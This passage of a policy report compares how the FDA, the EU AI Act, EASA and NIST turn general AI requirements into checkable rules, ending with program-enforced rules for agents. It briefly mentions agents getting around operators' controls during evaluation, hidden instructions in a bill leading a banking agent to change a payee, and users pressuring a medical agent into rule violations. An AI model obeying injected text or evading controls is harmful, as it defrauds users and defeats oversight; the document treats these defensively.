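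Under a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA plans to let about 40 manufacturers offer certain digital devices before authorisation, provided they collect data from actual use and apply for authorisation later (Mondaq, *TEMPO Pilot Enrollment Begins*, 2026). The Taiwanese journalist 康 reports in *美國FDA推試點計畫 加速生成式AI醫療設備上市* (2026) that the pilot has admitted generative AI products from Cadence and Limbic. The FDA is thus gaining experience with particular products before it has rules for them.

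*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026 and had received hundreds of comments by November. The discussion paper is not guidance and sets no requirements. It proposes rating risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how serious a wrong output would be. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that testing would have two stages, inspired by how doctors qualify: benchmarks of knowledge and safe behaviour, then evidence from real or realistic clinical conditions. Covington notes that the discussion paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, so an assessor could not yet use these risk ratings to reject a device.

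The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could work for errors that users notice, such as a draft report that describes the wrong lung. It would work less well for omissions, because monitoring would reveal them only if somebody checked a sample of outputs against the original records.

The discussion paper makes the manufacturer of a device built on a general-purpose model responsible for evaluating the finished device. The model's developer could voluntarily file information about the model with the FDA, and several manufacturers could then refer to the same file. This would save work without treating the model as safe for every use. If the hospital's record summariser counted as a medical device, its manufacturer could not rely on the model developer's tests and would have to measure how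 often the product left out an allergy. The paper does not settle which generative AI products count as medical devices, so it is unclear whether the FDA would review such a summariser.

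## European law: the same requirements for every sector, then exceptions

The FDA studies one device and then writes requirements for its category. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, instead starts with a single list of requirements for every AI system it classes as high-risk, from software that sorts job applications to the safety controls of a robot. These are cross-sector rules, as opposed to sector rules, which are written for one industry.

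The EU left the details to technical standards, which were not ready in time. An amendment took effect in July 2026, six days before the first high-risk requirements were due to apply. It postponed those requirements and moved machinery to its own law.

### One list for many industries

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a product. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan as examples of high-risk uses. AI is also high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a product that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess, as may be the case in robot-assisted surgery.

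Systems of both kinds face the same requirements, set out in seven articles. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, document the design, make the system log events, give users the information they need, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

None of the seven articles contains a number. The Act relies instead on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a provider that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for writing these standards.

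The standards matter even more because many providers check their own systems. Independent assessors called notified bodies examine some products before sale. But among the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, only biometric systems currently involve a notified body, according to the European Parliament and Council's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The maker of a CV sorter assesses its own product, and a public authority may look at it later. Makers of some regulated products can also choose a procedure that relies on harmonised standards instead of a notified body. In all these cases, the standard may be the only detailed set of criteria that anyone applies before sale.

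### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a system to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life. The provider must declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. An assessor could therefore reject a system if its instructions give no figure, or if it falls short of the declared figure when the test is repeated. Showing that an honestly declared figure is too low is much harder, because "appropriate" is hard to verify. NASA includes the word on its list of unverifiable terms.

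Accuracy alone reveals little about how useful a program is. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 50 of them are suitable. Program A rejects everyone, so it is right about the 950 unsuitable applicants and has an accuracy of 95%. Program B forwards 45 of the suitable applicants and 95 of the unsuitable ones to the recruiter. It is right in 45 + 855 = 900 cases, an accuracy of 90%, but a recruiter would prefer it because it finds most of the suitable applicants.

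A cross-sector standard can deal with part of this problem. It could require providers to choose a metric that reflects the harm at stake, test on data the developers have not seen, report uncertainty, and give separate results for different groups of people. An assessor could then reject Program A, because overall accuracy does not measure how many suitable applicants are rejected. These rules would also suit a pedestrian detector. They would have exposed the problem with SMIRK's accuracy figure, which depended partly on how many cubes and pyramids were in the test set.

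The standard can't determine whether passing on 45 out of 50 is enough, because a tolerable rate of missed applicants has no bearing on a tolerable rate of missed pedestrians. Even the FDA's much narrower category for retinal software sets no minimum.

A standard for recruitment software could go further. It might require a program to put forward at least 90% of the applicants whom two experienced recruiters had independently judged suitable, in a test with at least 900 such applicants. With only 50 suitable applicants, a measured rate of 90% has an uncertainty of about eight percentage points either way. With 900 it has about two, so a result of 84% would be a clear failure. The requirement could still be a bad one, since the recruiters' judgement might itself be biased, but it would be definite enough for critics to challenge.

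If the EU lists a standard that stays vague about accuracy, a provider that has followed every step can rely on the presumption of conformity. The authority then has to argue that the system's accuracy was not appropriate, with no agreed figure to compare it to.

### The case for standards by sector

In *Too broad to handle* (2024), the legal scholar Mélanie Gornet says she thinks this vagueness comes from the Act's design. The Act classifies high-risk systems by their sector of use but gives all of them the same obligations. She writes that standards have to "remain at a high level", because technical requirements are too difficult to define without a context. She proposes writing standards for particular sectors, where they could be stricter.

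Gornet develops the argument in her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), for which she analysed 436 charters of AI ethics and interviewed experts who were drafting the standards in JTC 21. The EU based the Act partly on principles from such charters and then expected standards to turn the law into technical criteria. According to Gornet, the standards bodies avoided hard choices about values by staying general, so the standards went back to repeating the principles. She saw this risk in the "AI trustworthiness framework", the main standard for complying with the Act.

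The thesis dates from November 2024, with updates in March 2025, so it covers work in progress, and later drafts may be more precise. Breadth also doesn't explain every problem, since a committee writing a standard for hospital software alone could have the following ones too. The experts told Gornet about pressure to deliver on time and confusion over fundamental rights, which are unfamiliar to technical specialists. Large companies could send teams, while academics and civil society groups struggled to find the time and money to take part.

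The usual reply is that sector standards should build on a common base. This is now EU policy for regulated products. In the amending law, the European Parliament and Council say the Commission should request standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product-safety law. Those standards should draw on the harmonised standards for both laws. The arrangement resembles that of IEC 61508 and its versions for process plants and machinery. Each industry would not have to argue again that test data should be separate from training data, and a supplier to several industries could keep one set of procedures.

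The reply is sound but has two weaknesses. First, the sector standards are supposed to build on general standards already published in the Official Journal, so delays to the general standards also delay the sector ones. Second, the policy covers only companies that are also subject to product-safety law. CV-sorting and credit-scoring systems have no such law, and so no second set of standards, even though these are the systems whose makers mostly assess their own compliance.

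Gornet also objects that the Act delegates value judgements to private standards bodies, in which large multinational companies are over-represented. Her proposal to write standards by sector would give these bodies more power, because a standard that allowed recruitment software to reject one suitable applicant in ten would contain a much bigger value judgement than one that asked for "appropriate" accuracy. A vague standard is hardly more democratic, though, because it leaves each provider to make the same judgement alone. Anyone who can read a published number can dispute it, but many standards are behind paywalls. Gornet notes that this may change, since the EU's highest court has found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

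### Postponing the requirements

The Commission proposed to amend the Act in November 2025, in a package known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final text gives two main reasons for the delay: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment arrangements. The European Parliament and Council set these new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
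| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had proposed a more flexible start date, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. The requirements would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission decided that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both rejected this in favour of fixed dates.

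The Commission's version would have spared companies from having to comply with "appropriate accuracy" before anyone had explained it. But it would also have made the law's start depend on committees in which the regulated companies are well represented, and a company that disliked the requirements would have had little reason to hurry. Fixed dates remove the temptation to delay, but the requirements could then take effect before the standards are finished, which the postponement was meant to prevent.

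The amendment also clarifies an exception for older systems. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This is a familiar way to treat machines, whose designs stay as safe as they were, but it suits trained models less well. A CV sorter trained on the applicants of 2026 may get worse as jobs and CVs change, even though its design is the same, and the exception gives the provider an incentive to leave it unchanged.

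### Machinery leaves and medical devices stay

The sharpest dispute was over products that already had their own safety laws. The AI Act lists these laws in an annex with two sections. For products covered by Section A, the high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products covered by Section B, which include aircraft, hardly any of the Act applies directly, and the EU is supposed to write the requirements into each sector's own rules.

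Parliament wanted to move every product law from Section A to Section B, according to Cuatrecasas. The cross-sector requirements would then have applied directly only to the listed uses. The Council favoured a sectoral approach for machinery, and the compromise moved machinery alone. McGinley (2026), in *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*, calls this issue a sticking point in the negotiations. Parliament adopted the compromise in place of its own March amendments on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, 2026).

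Manufacturers argue for an exception because following two laws would duplicate work. For example, a company that makes a robot arm with an AI system to detect people nearby might have to assess the same hazard twice, keep two sets of documents and follow standards from two committees that had not coordinated their work. According to the amending law, applying both laws to machinery "might lead to overlaps".

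"Might" is a cautious word, and the same law contains the counterargument. The AI Act covers risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, which older product laws don't address in detail. The Act also lets companies combine its risk assessment with the one they already do, which would leave them with one longer assessment instead of two. The European Parliament and Council have told the Commission to issue guidelines by 1 August 2027 explaining how to do this.

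A better argument for the move is that the people who write machinery standards know how hard a robot may press on a hand and how to measure that force. They can judge how often the detector may miss a person, given the speed of the arm and the force limit that applies when it does. A committee that also covers exams and credit scores lacks the expertise to choose that figure.

Trade unions have reason to worry that some protections may be lost when AI requirements are moved into the machinery law. The Commission must add these requirements through delegated acts, detailed rules it can adopt without a full legislative process. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the clauses, which require the new rules to reflect the seven articles on high-risk systems and four others, on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. All of these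 are duties of the manufacturer.

The list omits the AI Act's duties for organisations that use a high-risk system. An employer who installs one must assign competent people to oversee it and must inform workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace. These duties no longer apply to AI covered by the machinery law. General workplace safety law still requires employers to inform and consult workers about risks, so people beside the robot arm will still have some protection. But they lose an explicit right to be told that the system watching for them is an AI system, and the amendment does not replace that right.

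A delay in the delegated acts could create a second gap. The acts are meant to apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament or the Council has two months to object after the Commission notifies them of the acts, and can extend that period by another two months, so the Commission should finish by about the start of April 2028 to allow for an extension. If the acts are late, AI in machinery will be outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements and won't yet have its own. Machines would still have to meet the rest of the machinery law.

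Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers who follow the AI Act's harmonised standards will also be presumed to conform to the machinery law. So for a while, the robot's AI may be held to the same general standards as before, under a different law.

The amendment also redefines "safety component", the term used to determine which AI in products is high-risk. AI counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI meant only to assist users or improve performance does not have a safety function. An AI system that speeds up a packaging machine, so that workers have to reach in more often to clear jams, makes injuries more likely. But it arguably falls outside the definition because it has no safety purpose and hasn't failed, much like the delivery scheduler that increased the demands on the float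 switch.

Medical devices, by contrast, remain in Section A, so the AI Act applies to them directly. But the Commission can limit particular requirements where device law offers equal or better protection, provided that overall protection doesn't fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers. For instance, it might decide that a maker that has already supplied clinical evidence of a retinal screening program's performance under device law need not show "appropriate accuracy" again under the AI Act.

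| | Machinery | Medical devices | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the AI requirements apply | In the machinery law, once the Commission adds them | In the AI Act, minus any that the Commission limits | In aviation rules |
| Instruction to the rule-writers | The AI Act's requirements must be "reflected" | Protection must be equivalent or higher | The AI Act's requirements must be "taken into account" |
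| Deadline in the amendment | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 | None |
| If the rule-writers do nothing | No specific high-risk AI requirements | All the AI Act's requirements apply | Existing aviation rules continue |

The most important difference is in the bottom row. If the Commission misses its deadline for medical devices, manufacturers will have to do some work twice, but if it misses the deadline for machinery, the AI-specific work may not be required of anyone. A device maker who wants relief also has to persuade the Commission that device law already covers a particular point, whereas a machine maker is already outside the Act and benefits from any delay.

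### Aviation's own general layer

Aviation had this sectoral arrangement from the start. The amendment only added a paragraph to each of seven articles of the civil aviation law. Under these paragraphs, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes rules about AI safety components. The amendment keeps the existing authorities and certification procedures.

Most of the work falls to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs. EASA had its own plan to build a framework from the top down. It published a roadmap in May 2023 and the second issue of a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (283 pages), in March 2024. Level 1 AI assists a person, for example by analysing information for a pilot. Level 2 AI works together with people and can make decisions or act under human oversight.

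The concept paper became the basis for rulemaking task RMT.0742. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the task, divides the work into four parts. EASA first designs a general framework for aviation, then writes general guidance on how to comply with it. Next it adapts the rules for the aviation domains named in the AI Act, and finally those for other domains such as airports. The document lists 17 sets of rules to amend, including those on aircraft design, pilot licensing, drones and baggage handling.

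The first proposal, notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07, covers the general framework. EASA opened it for comment on 10 November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as a set of general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety and help the industry innovate.

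### From an objective to a requirement

One of the general objectives in EASA's approach concerns bias. *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an EASA presentation about the proposal, tells developers to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias in either the data or the trained model. An assessor could reject little based on this objective alone. The requirements for each domain have to specify who might be treated unfairly, what harm would follow, how to measure it and how much is too much.

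Air traffic control makes a good test. Controllers give pilots instructions by radio, and pilots repeat them so that the controller can catch misunderstandings. Suppose a program also listens and warns the controller when a pilot repeats an altitude wrongly. The figures are invented. Of the errors the controller misses, the program catches 80% for most pilots but only 50% for pilots with one accent, because the training data contained few recordings of them.

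For most pilots, 20% of those errors get past the program. For the others it is 50%, or two and a half times as many. The average barely shows this. If pilots with that accent make 5% of the errors, the overall detection rate is

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 50% = 78.5%.

The controller may also find that accent harder to understand. If so, the program will tend to fail when the controller does, which is when people most need it. This would be a common cause failure.

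An air traffic rule could turn the objective into a checkable requirement: "The program shall detect at least 75% of wrongly repeated altitudes in every accent group that accounts for more than 2% of the traffic." The test would need enough recordings from each group, made over real radios with cockpit noise. The 75% would have to come from a safety assessment of how often aircraft may climb or descend to the wrong altitude. This requires knowledge of a particular airspace, which the general framework cannot contain.

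At an airport, the same objective might translate into a different requirement or none. A camera that detects runway debris doesn't treat anyone unfairly, but it could miss objects in snow if all its training images came from southern Spain. An airport rule would probably address whether the training data represent the conditions of use, and not mention fairness.

Developers have trouble with this translation too. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about operations into evidence about a trained model. The developer has to define the conditions in which the whole system will operate, then the narrower conditions that the AI part must handle, then the neural networks themselves, and keep the links between them traceable. In the radio example,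 somebody must be able to trace the assumption that pilots from 40 countries use the airspace to the recordings in the training set. AMLAS calls for a similar chain, but a link can easily go missing, as it did with SMIRK's borrowed target of 93%.

Some general rules need little adaptation. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests one for AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. A tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output for a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

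Xcert AI, a program that helps engineers with certification paperwork, was a finalist in a contest that EASA held in September 2026. Under this rule, an assessor would ask whether engineers check each of its answers against the regulations, and a week of observation could show that they don't. The rule also applies to maintenance software, because it depends on who checks the output, which can be established in any workplace. Each domain would still decide how much qualification a given level of risk requires.

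### Waiting for the second proposal

*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to publish a second proposal in 2026 that would fit the general framework into the rules of each domain. EASA had not published it by the beginning of December 2026. It had issued three numbered proposals that year by then. The first two, opened in April and July, deal with airports and environmental standards, and the third, opened in September, updates the design rules for large aeroplanes.

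Comments on the first proposal closed on 10 March 2026. In September, Ryan found that EASA had not yet responded to them, so there was no official account of the objections or of what the agency would change.

EASA also wants an AI system to explain its outputs at a level of detail that fits the situation, which gives an assessor little guidance until somebody describes the situation. A pilot with ten seconds to choose a runway can't use the long explanation that an accident investigator would have months to study. The domain rules will have to specify the level of detail, which will probably differ between the cockpit and the maintenance hangar.

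Meanwhile, EASA is still expanding its general guidance. In June 2026 it released a proposed third issue of its concept paper (EASA, 2026), which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems based on explicit rules and logic) and Level 3, or "advanced automation". At Level 3, the responsible person may be far away or not involved at all during the operation. Comments closed on 12 August. EASA has drafted this general guidance for aircraft systems that work without a pilot's attention before proposing domain rules for systems that assist a pilot.

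One argument for this order is that research on Level 3 could show that the general concepts need to change, and changing them is easier before 17 sets of rules depend on them. The drawback is that EASA has had little chance to learn from the domains. If it had first written complete rules for one domain, such as air traffic control, it might have found that its objective on bias needed a way to set limits for each group, and could have added this to the general text.

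### Assessors who already know the sector

Both the AI Act and EASA began with general requirements, and in both cases the specific part is late. But aviation's general objectives are much more likely to become checkable, because they cover only one industry.

European rules for large aeroplanes already help an aviation assessor decide what "appropriate" means, because they link the severity of a failure to how often it may happen. A failure that would normally destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which engineers take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. EASA wants the evidence for an AI system to link clearly to this safety assessment. If an AI system contributes to such a failure, the developer has to show how the rest of the aircraft keeps the total rate below the limit. No test could establish a figure that low for a neural network alone, so the developer will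 usually need independent protections around it, as the engineers with the overflowing tank did. The AI Act has no comparable scale for a CV sorter, and it would be hard to invent one that also worked for exams and surgical robots.

Aviation also had its assessors before it had rules for AI. EASA and the national authorities can demand test data, watch a system being developed and refuse to certify it. The agency's 2026 paper recommends that authorities consider what expertise and access they need themselves and what they should leave to an independent assessment. Under the AI Act, the EU has had to build much of this system while writing the rules, and one reason for the delay was that member states were slow to put national authorities in place.

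Because an assessor needs to know both the technology and the product, the European Parliament and Council introduced codes that specify what each notified body may assess. Some codes cover types of product, others biometric systems, and others the underlying AI technology, so a body might qualify for both medical devices and a certain kind of model. This should help with products, but not with the many listed uses that never go to a notified body.

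Aviation's advantage has limits. Its assessors have decades of experience with engines and flight controls, but much less experience assessing fairness or whether a cockpit assistant encourages emotional attachment, which EASA's objectives also cover. Aviation is also a broad industry, with domains on EASA's list ranging from air traffic control to ground handling, so a framework that fits all of them will be vague about each.

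The machinery settlement gives the Commission a similar task, because it has to turn the AI Act's requirements into rules for machines as different as packaging lines and robot arms by August 2028. EASA started its equivalent work with a 283-page concept paper and an expert staff, and more than two and a half years later it has not yet published the rules for any domain.

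## The US risk management framework and the rules for a single agent

The US government's general framework for AI risk is voluntary, unlike the EU's AI Act, which will bind companies that sell high-risk systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes standards and guidance but doesn't regulate, released the framework in January 2023. NIST describes it as independent of any sector or use, so a bank, a hospital and an airline can all use it.

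The other extreme is a set of written rules for one AI agent with one job. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose actions and software tools to carry them out, for example to cancel a booking in an airline's database. A program can check some of the rules each time the agent tries to act.

### Four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

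- *Govern*: set up policies, responsibilities and training.
- *Map*: describe the system's purpose, setting and users, and identify what could go wrong.
- *Measure*: test the system and monitor its risks.
- *Manage*: decide which risks to act on, and respond to them.

Each function has categories, and each category has subcategories that briefly state an outcome. Under Map 1.5, for example, the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it will accept. The category on evaluating systems has 13 subcategories, covering subjects from reliability to environmental impact.

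NIST lets users of its framework select some subcategories and leave out the rest. Once they have a governance structure, they can take the functions in any order. A companion Playbook, also voluntary, suggests actions for each subcategory. Outside assessors can check a system, and so can the organisation's own experts if they were not front-line developers of that system.

The text of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is likely to change. According to a note now attached to it, NIST is revising the framework, and the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Those deletions would affect which risks the framework prompts organisations to consider, but not how an assessor could check them.

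### What would count as failing

The main subcategory on safety is Measure 2.6. It covers regular evaluation and a demonstration that the system is safe, that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that it can fail safely. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protections are in place.

Suppose two airlines use the same agent, and it wrongly cancels 500 bookings a year at each. The first airline's written limit is 10 wrongful cancellations a year, and the second's is 10,000. An assessor could find that the first airline fails this part of Measure 2.6 and the second meets it. The assessor could also object if an airline had no written tolerance or had never measured its errors, but nothing in the subcategory would help the assessor show that a limit of 10,000 is too high.

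IEC 61508 also leaves the tolerable accident rate for others to set, but it gives engineers a way to convert that rate into a safety integrity level, which NIST does not.

The Playbook adds useful suggestions for Measure 2.6. In a copy from the privacy group EPIC, they include stress-testing the system beyond its known limits, tracking several kinds of error, recreating the conditions of past incidents and practising the response to new ones. None of them includes a pass mark, so a company could follow the suggestion to stress-test its agent even if the agent failed the test.

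NIST's example of a system requirement, "the system shall respect the privacy of its users", has the same problem as the requirement that a robot be "appropriately gentle".

### Profiles and overlays in 2026

NIST expects users to add detail through profiles. According to *AI RMF Profiles* (NIST, 2023), a use-case profile applies the framework to one setting, such as hiring, while a cross-sectoral profile covers technology used in many industries, such as large language models. A third kind compares an organisation's current practice with its target. NIST prescribes no template, so writers choose how precise to make a profile.

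In July 2024, NIST published a profile for generative AI that lists risks and proposes actions for managing them (*AI Risk Management Framework*, project overview page). A profile for critical infrastructure is still only a concept note, which Sheh and Stanley published in April 2026 (*Concept Note*).

A separate Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's older cybersecurity framework to AI. The December 2025 draft gives each cybersecurity outcome a priority from 1 to 3 (Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*). By April 2026, NIST was asking whether to add a fourth level, replace the scale or drop priorities (NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions*, 2026). Under one sample entry, organisations should give AI systems unique, traceable identities and credentials. An assessor can check this, because ten agents sharing one login would fail. For defending against AI-enabled attacks,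 the draft's advice on identities and credentials is mostly that standard practices apply.

Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* reports that a partnership led by the US Treasury, with executives from more than 100 financial institutions, finished a more detailed version for the financial industry in February 2026. It has 230 controls, and a reference guide gives examples of "effective evidence" for each, so an assessor at least knows what to ask for. Many of the controls still concern whether the organisation has a process. For example, one is to develop a policy on acceptable uses of AI. An assessor could confirm that the policy exists without learning whether the bank's agent pays the right people.

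Control overlays could add more. A control is a specific safeguard, such as limiting who can open a file, and NIST catalogues many of them in SP 800-53. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls, change their wording, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. Assessors can also reuse the existing assessment guidelines for these controls.

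NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. It had intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026, but in October its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed only an outline for predictive AI, the kind that sorts CVs or forecasts breakdowns. (The title follows a September 2026 executive order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The outline covers eleven example controls (NIST, 2026). It adds discussion to all eleven and a recommended value to one, but no new requirements. The overlay for agents comes last in the series, which NIST hopes to finish in 2027.

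ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST and two security agencies have also issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents get around their operators' controls during training or evaluation. One is to confirm containment before the agents resume work, and an assessor could check the logs to see whether this was done.

The existing control on "least privilege" shows what an overlay could do for an airline. Under the outline, organisations should identify the minimum access that each user, service and model needs. If an assessor found that a booking agent could open the payroll system, the airline would clearly fail the control. But an agent that handles cancellations has to be able to cancel tickets, and least privilege alone won't stop it from cancelling the wrong one. The airline also needs rules about individual actions to prevent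 that.

### How often agents have checkable rules

Researchers usually test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring method. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and looked for the rules that each agent was supposed to follow:

| What the benchmark stated | General-purpose agents | Agents for one domain |
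|---|---|---|
| No rules | 38 | 11 |
| Goals with undefined terms, such as "unsafe" | 14 | 5 |
| Checkable rules for the agent | 0 | 5 |
| Checkable rules for single tasks only | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 55 | 25 |

Only seven benchmarks, or 9%, stated concrete requirements that someone could check against a record of the agent's actions. The five with rules for the agent as a whole each covered a single domain, such as customer service. This makes sense because an agent with a dozen booking tools can make only a limited range of mistakes. But 20 of the 25 single-domain benchmarks had no such rules for the whole agent, so a narrow job isn't enough to ensure them.

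Hong and colleagues considered reconstructing the missing rules from how the benchmarks scored answers, but found contradictions. In one task from a benchmark for sales agents, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to judge whether a potential customer is "qualified" in light of recent discussions. In another task from the same benchmark, it is supposed to answer almost the same question, so no single rule could fit both.

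Benchmarks reflect what researchers choose to test, so companies may have stricter policies that never appear in them.

### What a simple program can enforce

Hong and colleagues then studied three agents in detail, for airline bookings, a car's voice assistant and medical records. They asked which requirements an ordinary program could enforce, without asking a second language model for its opinion. These are the results with GPT-5:

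| | Airline | Car | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 51 | 18 | 57 |
| Enforceable by a program | 42 | 17 | 34 |
| Tasks with a violation, without enforcement | At least 20% | 21% | 23% |
| Task success without enforcement | 68% | 59% | 59% |
| Task success with enforcement | 70% | 72% | 67% |

A program could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Simple checks, such as comparing the agent's request with a database entry, were enough for 88 of those 93.

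The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so a language model wrote one. Excluding this benchmark, the share rises to 59 of 69, or 86%. A rule classed as "enforceable" can still take a lot of work to implement. Hong and colleagues left out ten of the medical rules because they lacked the medical knowledge to complete them, for example to list the right dosage units for each drug.

Enforcement did not reduce task success in any of the three cases. On the airline tasks, the agent completed one more task out of 50, which could easily be chance. The gains for the car assistant and the medical agent were statistically significant, although the medical agent's lead over a version with more generic tools (64%) was not. Hong and colleagues suggest that enforcement helps because a blocked agent gets an error message explaining why, and can then try something else instead of finishing with the wrong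 result.

With enforcement, violations necessarily fell to zero, because the study counted only violations of rules that the program blocks. The figure does not cover the other 33 requirements. Better models also break fewer rules without enforcement. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o committed violations in 52% of cases and GPT-5 in at least 20%, and both are now well behind the best models. The case for enforcement is strongest where even rare errors are serious, or where users try to cause them. When simulated users pushed the medical agent to break a rule, it did so in 62% of tasks.

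The requirements that a program could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation and common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could block compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation". Anyone could check whether this rule was followed, but it would also deny compensation to a customer who writes "I want my money back".

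### From a risk tolerance to a rule

An airline could get from Measure 2.6 to an enforceable rule in six steps. The rule about flown flights comes from the airline benchmark, the ownership check is an example from Hong and colleagues, and the rest is invented.

| Step | Result | Human choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General aim | The remaining risk stays within the airline's tolerance | Managers decide to apply Measure 2.6 to the agent |
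| 2. Use-case decision | The agent may cancel bookings and pay refunds without asking an employee | Managers decide that faster service is worth the added risk |
| 3. Tolerance | At most 10 wrongful cancellations in 200,000 requests a year | Managers decide how much harm is acceptable, and what counts as wrongful |
| 4. Hazards | The agent cancels a partly used ticket, or somebody else's | Analysts decide which failures matter enough to include |
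| 5. Policy | Only the owner may cancel, and only before the first flight | Policy staff decide what to do about exceptions |
| 6. Program check | The condition below | Engineers decide which records to trust, and what happens if one is missing |

Before every cancellation, the program tests this condition:

logged-in customer = ticket owner AND no flight on the ticket has departed.

If either part is false, the program blocks the cancellation, whatever the agent has concluded from the conversation.

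The check changes the kind of evidence the airline needs. The airline tolerates one error in 20,000 requests. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that an agent meets this limit, it would need about 60,000 consecutive requests without a wrongful cancellation. With the check in place, an assessor can read the condition and try to cancel a partly used ticket, a stranger's ticket and one with no departure record, and a single successful attempt would show that the protection doesn't work.

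The condition works only if its data are correct and current. Suppose departures reach the database half an hour late, and one request in 1,000 concerns a ticket whose first flight left within that half hour. The check could then wrongly allow 200 requests a year, which is 20 times the tolerance. The customer's ID could also be wrong, because in the version that Hong and colleagues describe, the agent supplies it for the comparison. An impostor could get the agent to supply the real owner's ID, so taking the ID from the login would be safer.

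The rule could also be wrong even if the program enforces it perfectly. If the airline cancels a customer's second flight after the first has departed, the program will block a refund that the airline may owe. The policy staff in step 5 might send such cases to an employee.

Step 4 is hard because software can now list more hazards than anyone can read. For the medical agent, Hong and colleagues ran an automated version of STPA, the method that Rismani and colleagues applied to the sepsis alarm, and it produced 5,138 candidate requirements. They randomly sampled 4% of these, then merged, sampled again and split them, leaving 38. Random selection avoided bias in the study, but a hospital would have to decide which of the 5,138 requirements could lead to a patient being hurt if violated.

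### AI-GRACE

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, September 2026) proposes a systematic method for this kind of refinement. An organisation starts with its aims and legal obligations for one use of an agent, then looks for risks in seven areas, several of which refer to NIST's subcategories. For each important risk, it specifies what it must test before release, what it must prevent during operation and what records it must keep. It then compares these requirements with the technology it already has.

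Their example is a fictional bank whose assistant explains bills and helps customers pay them. One chain of reasoning runs as follows:

1. *Obligation:* the customer must consent to each payment.
2. *Risk:* hidden instructions in a bill lead the agent to change the payee.
3. *Control:* the customer approves one exact payee, amount, currency and date, and the payment service compares the payment with that approval. The agent has no way around this comparison.
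4. *Test:* someone changes the payee after approval, and the service must reject the payment.
5. *Record:* the bank keeps the proposal, the approval and the final transaction together.

The test in the fourth step could clearly fail. The bank in the example has not yet built or tested several of the protections, so it allows engineering work to continue but does not release the assistant. If the assistant later qualifies, the bank could authorise it at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. At that level, a person approves each consequential action. A separate document lists exactly what the assistant may do, because the level is only a summary.

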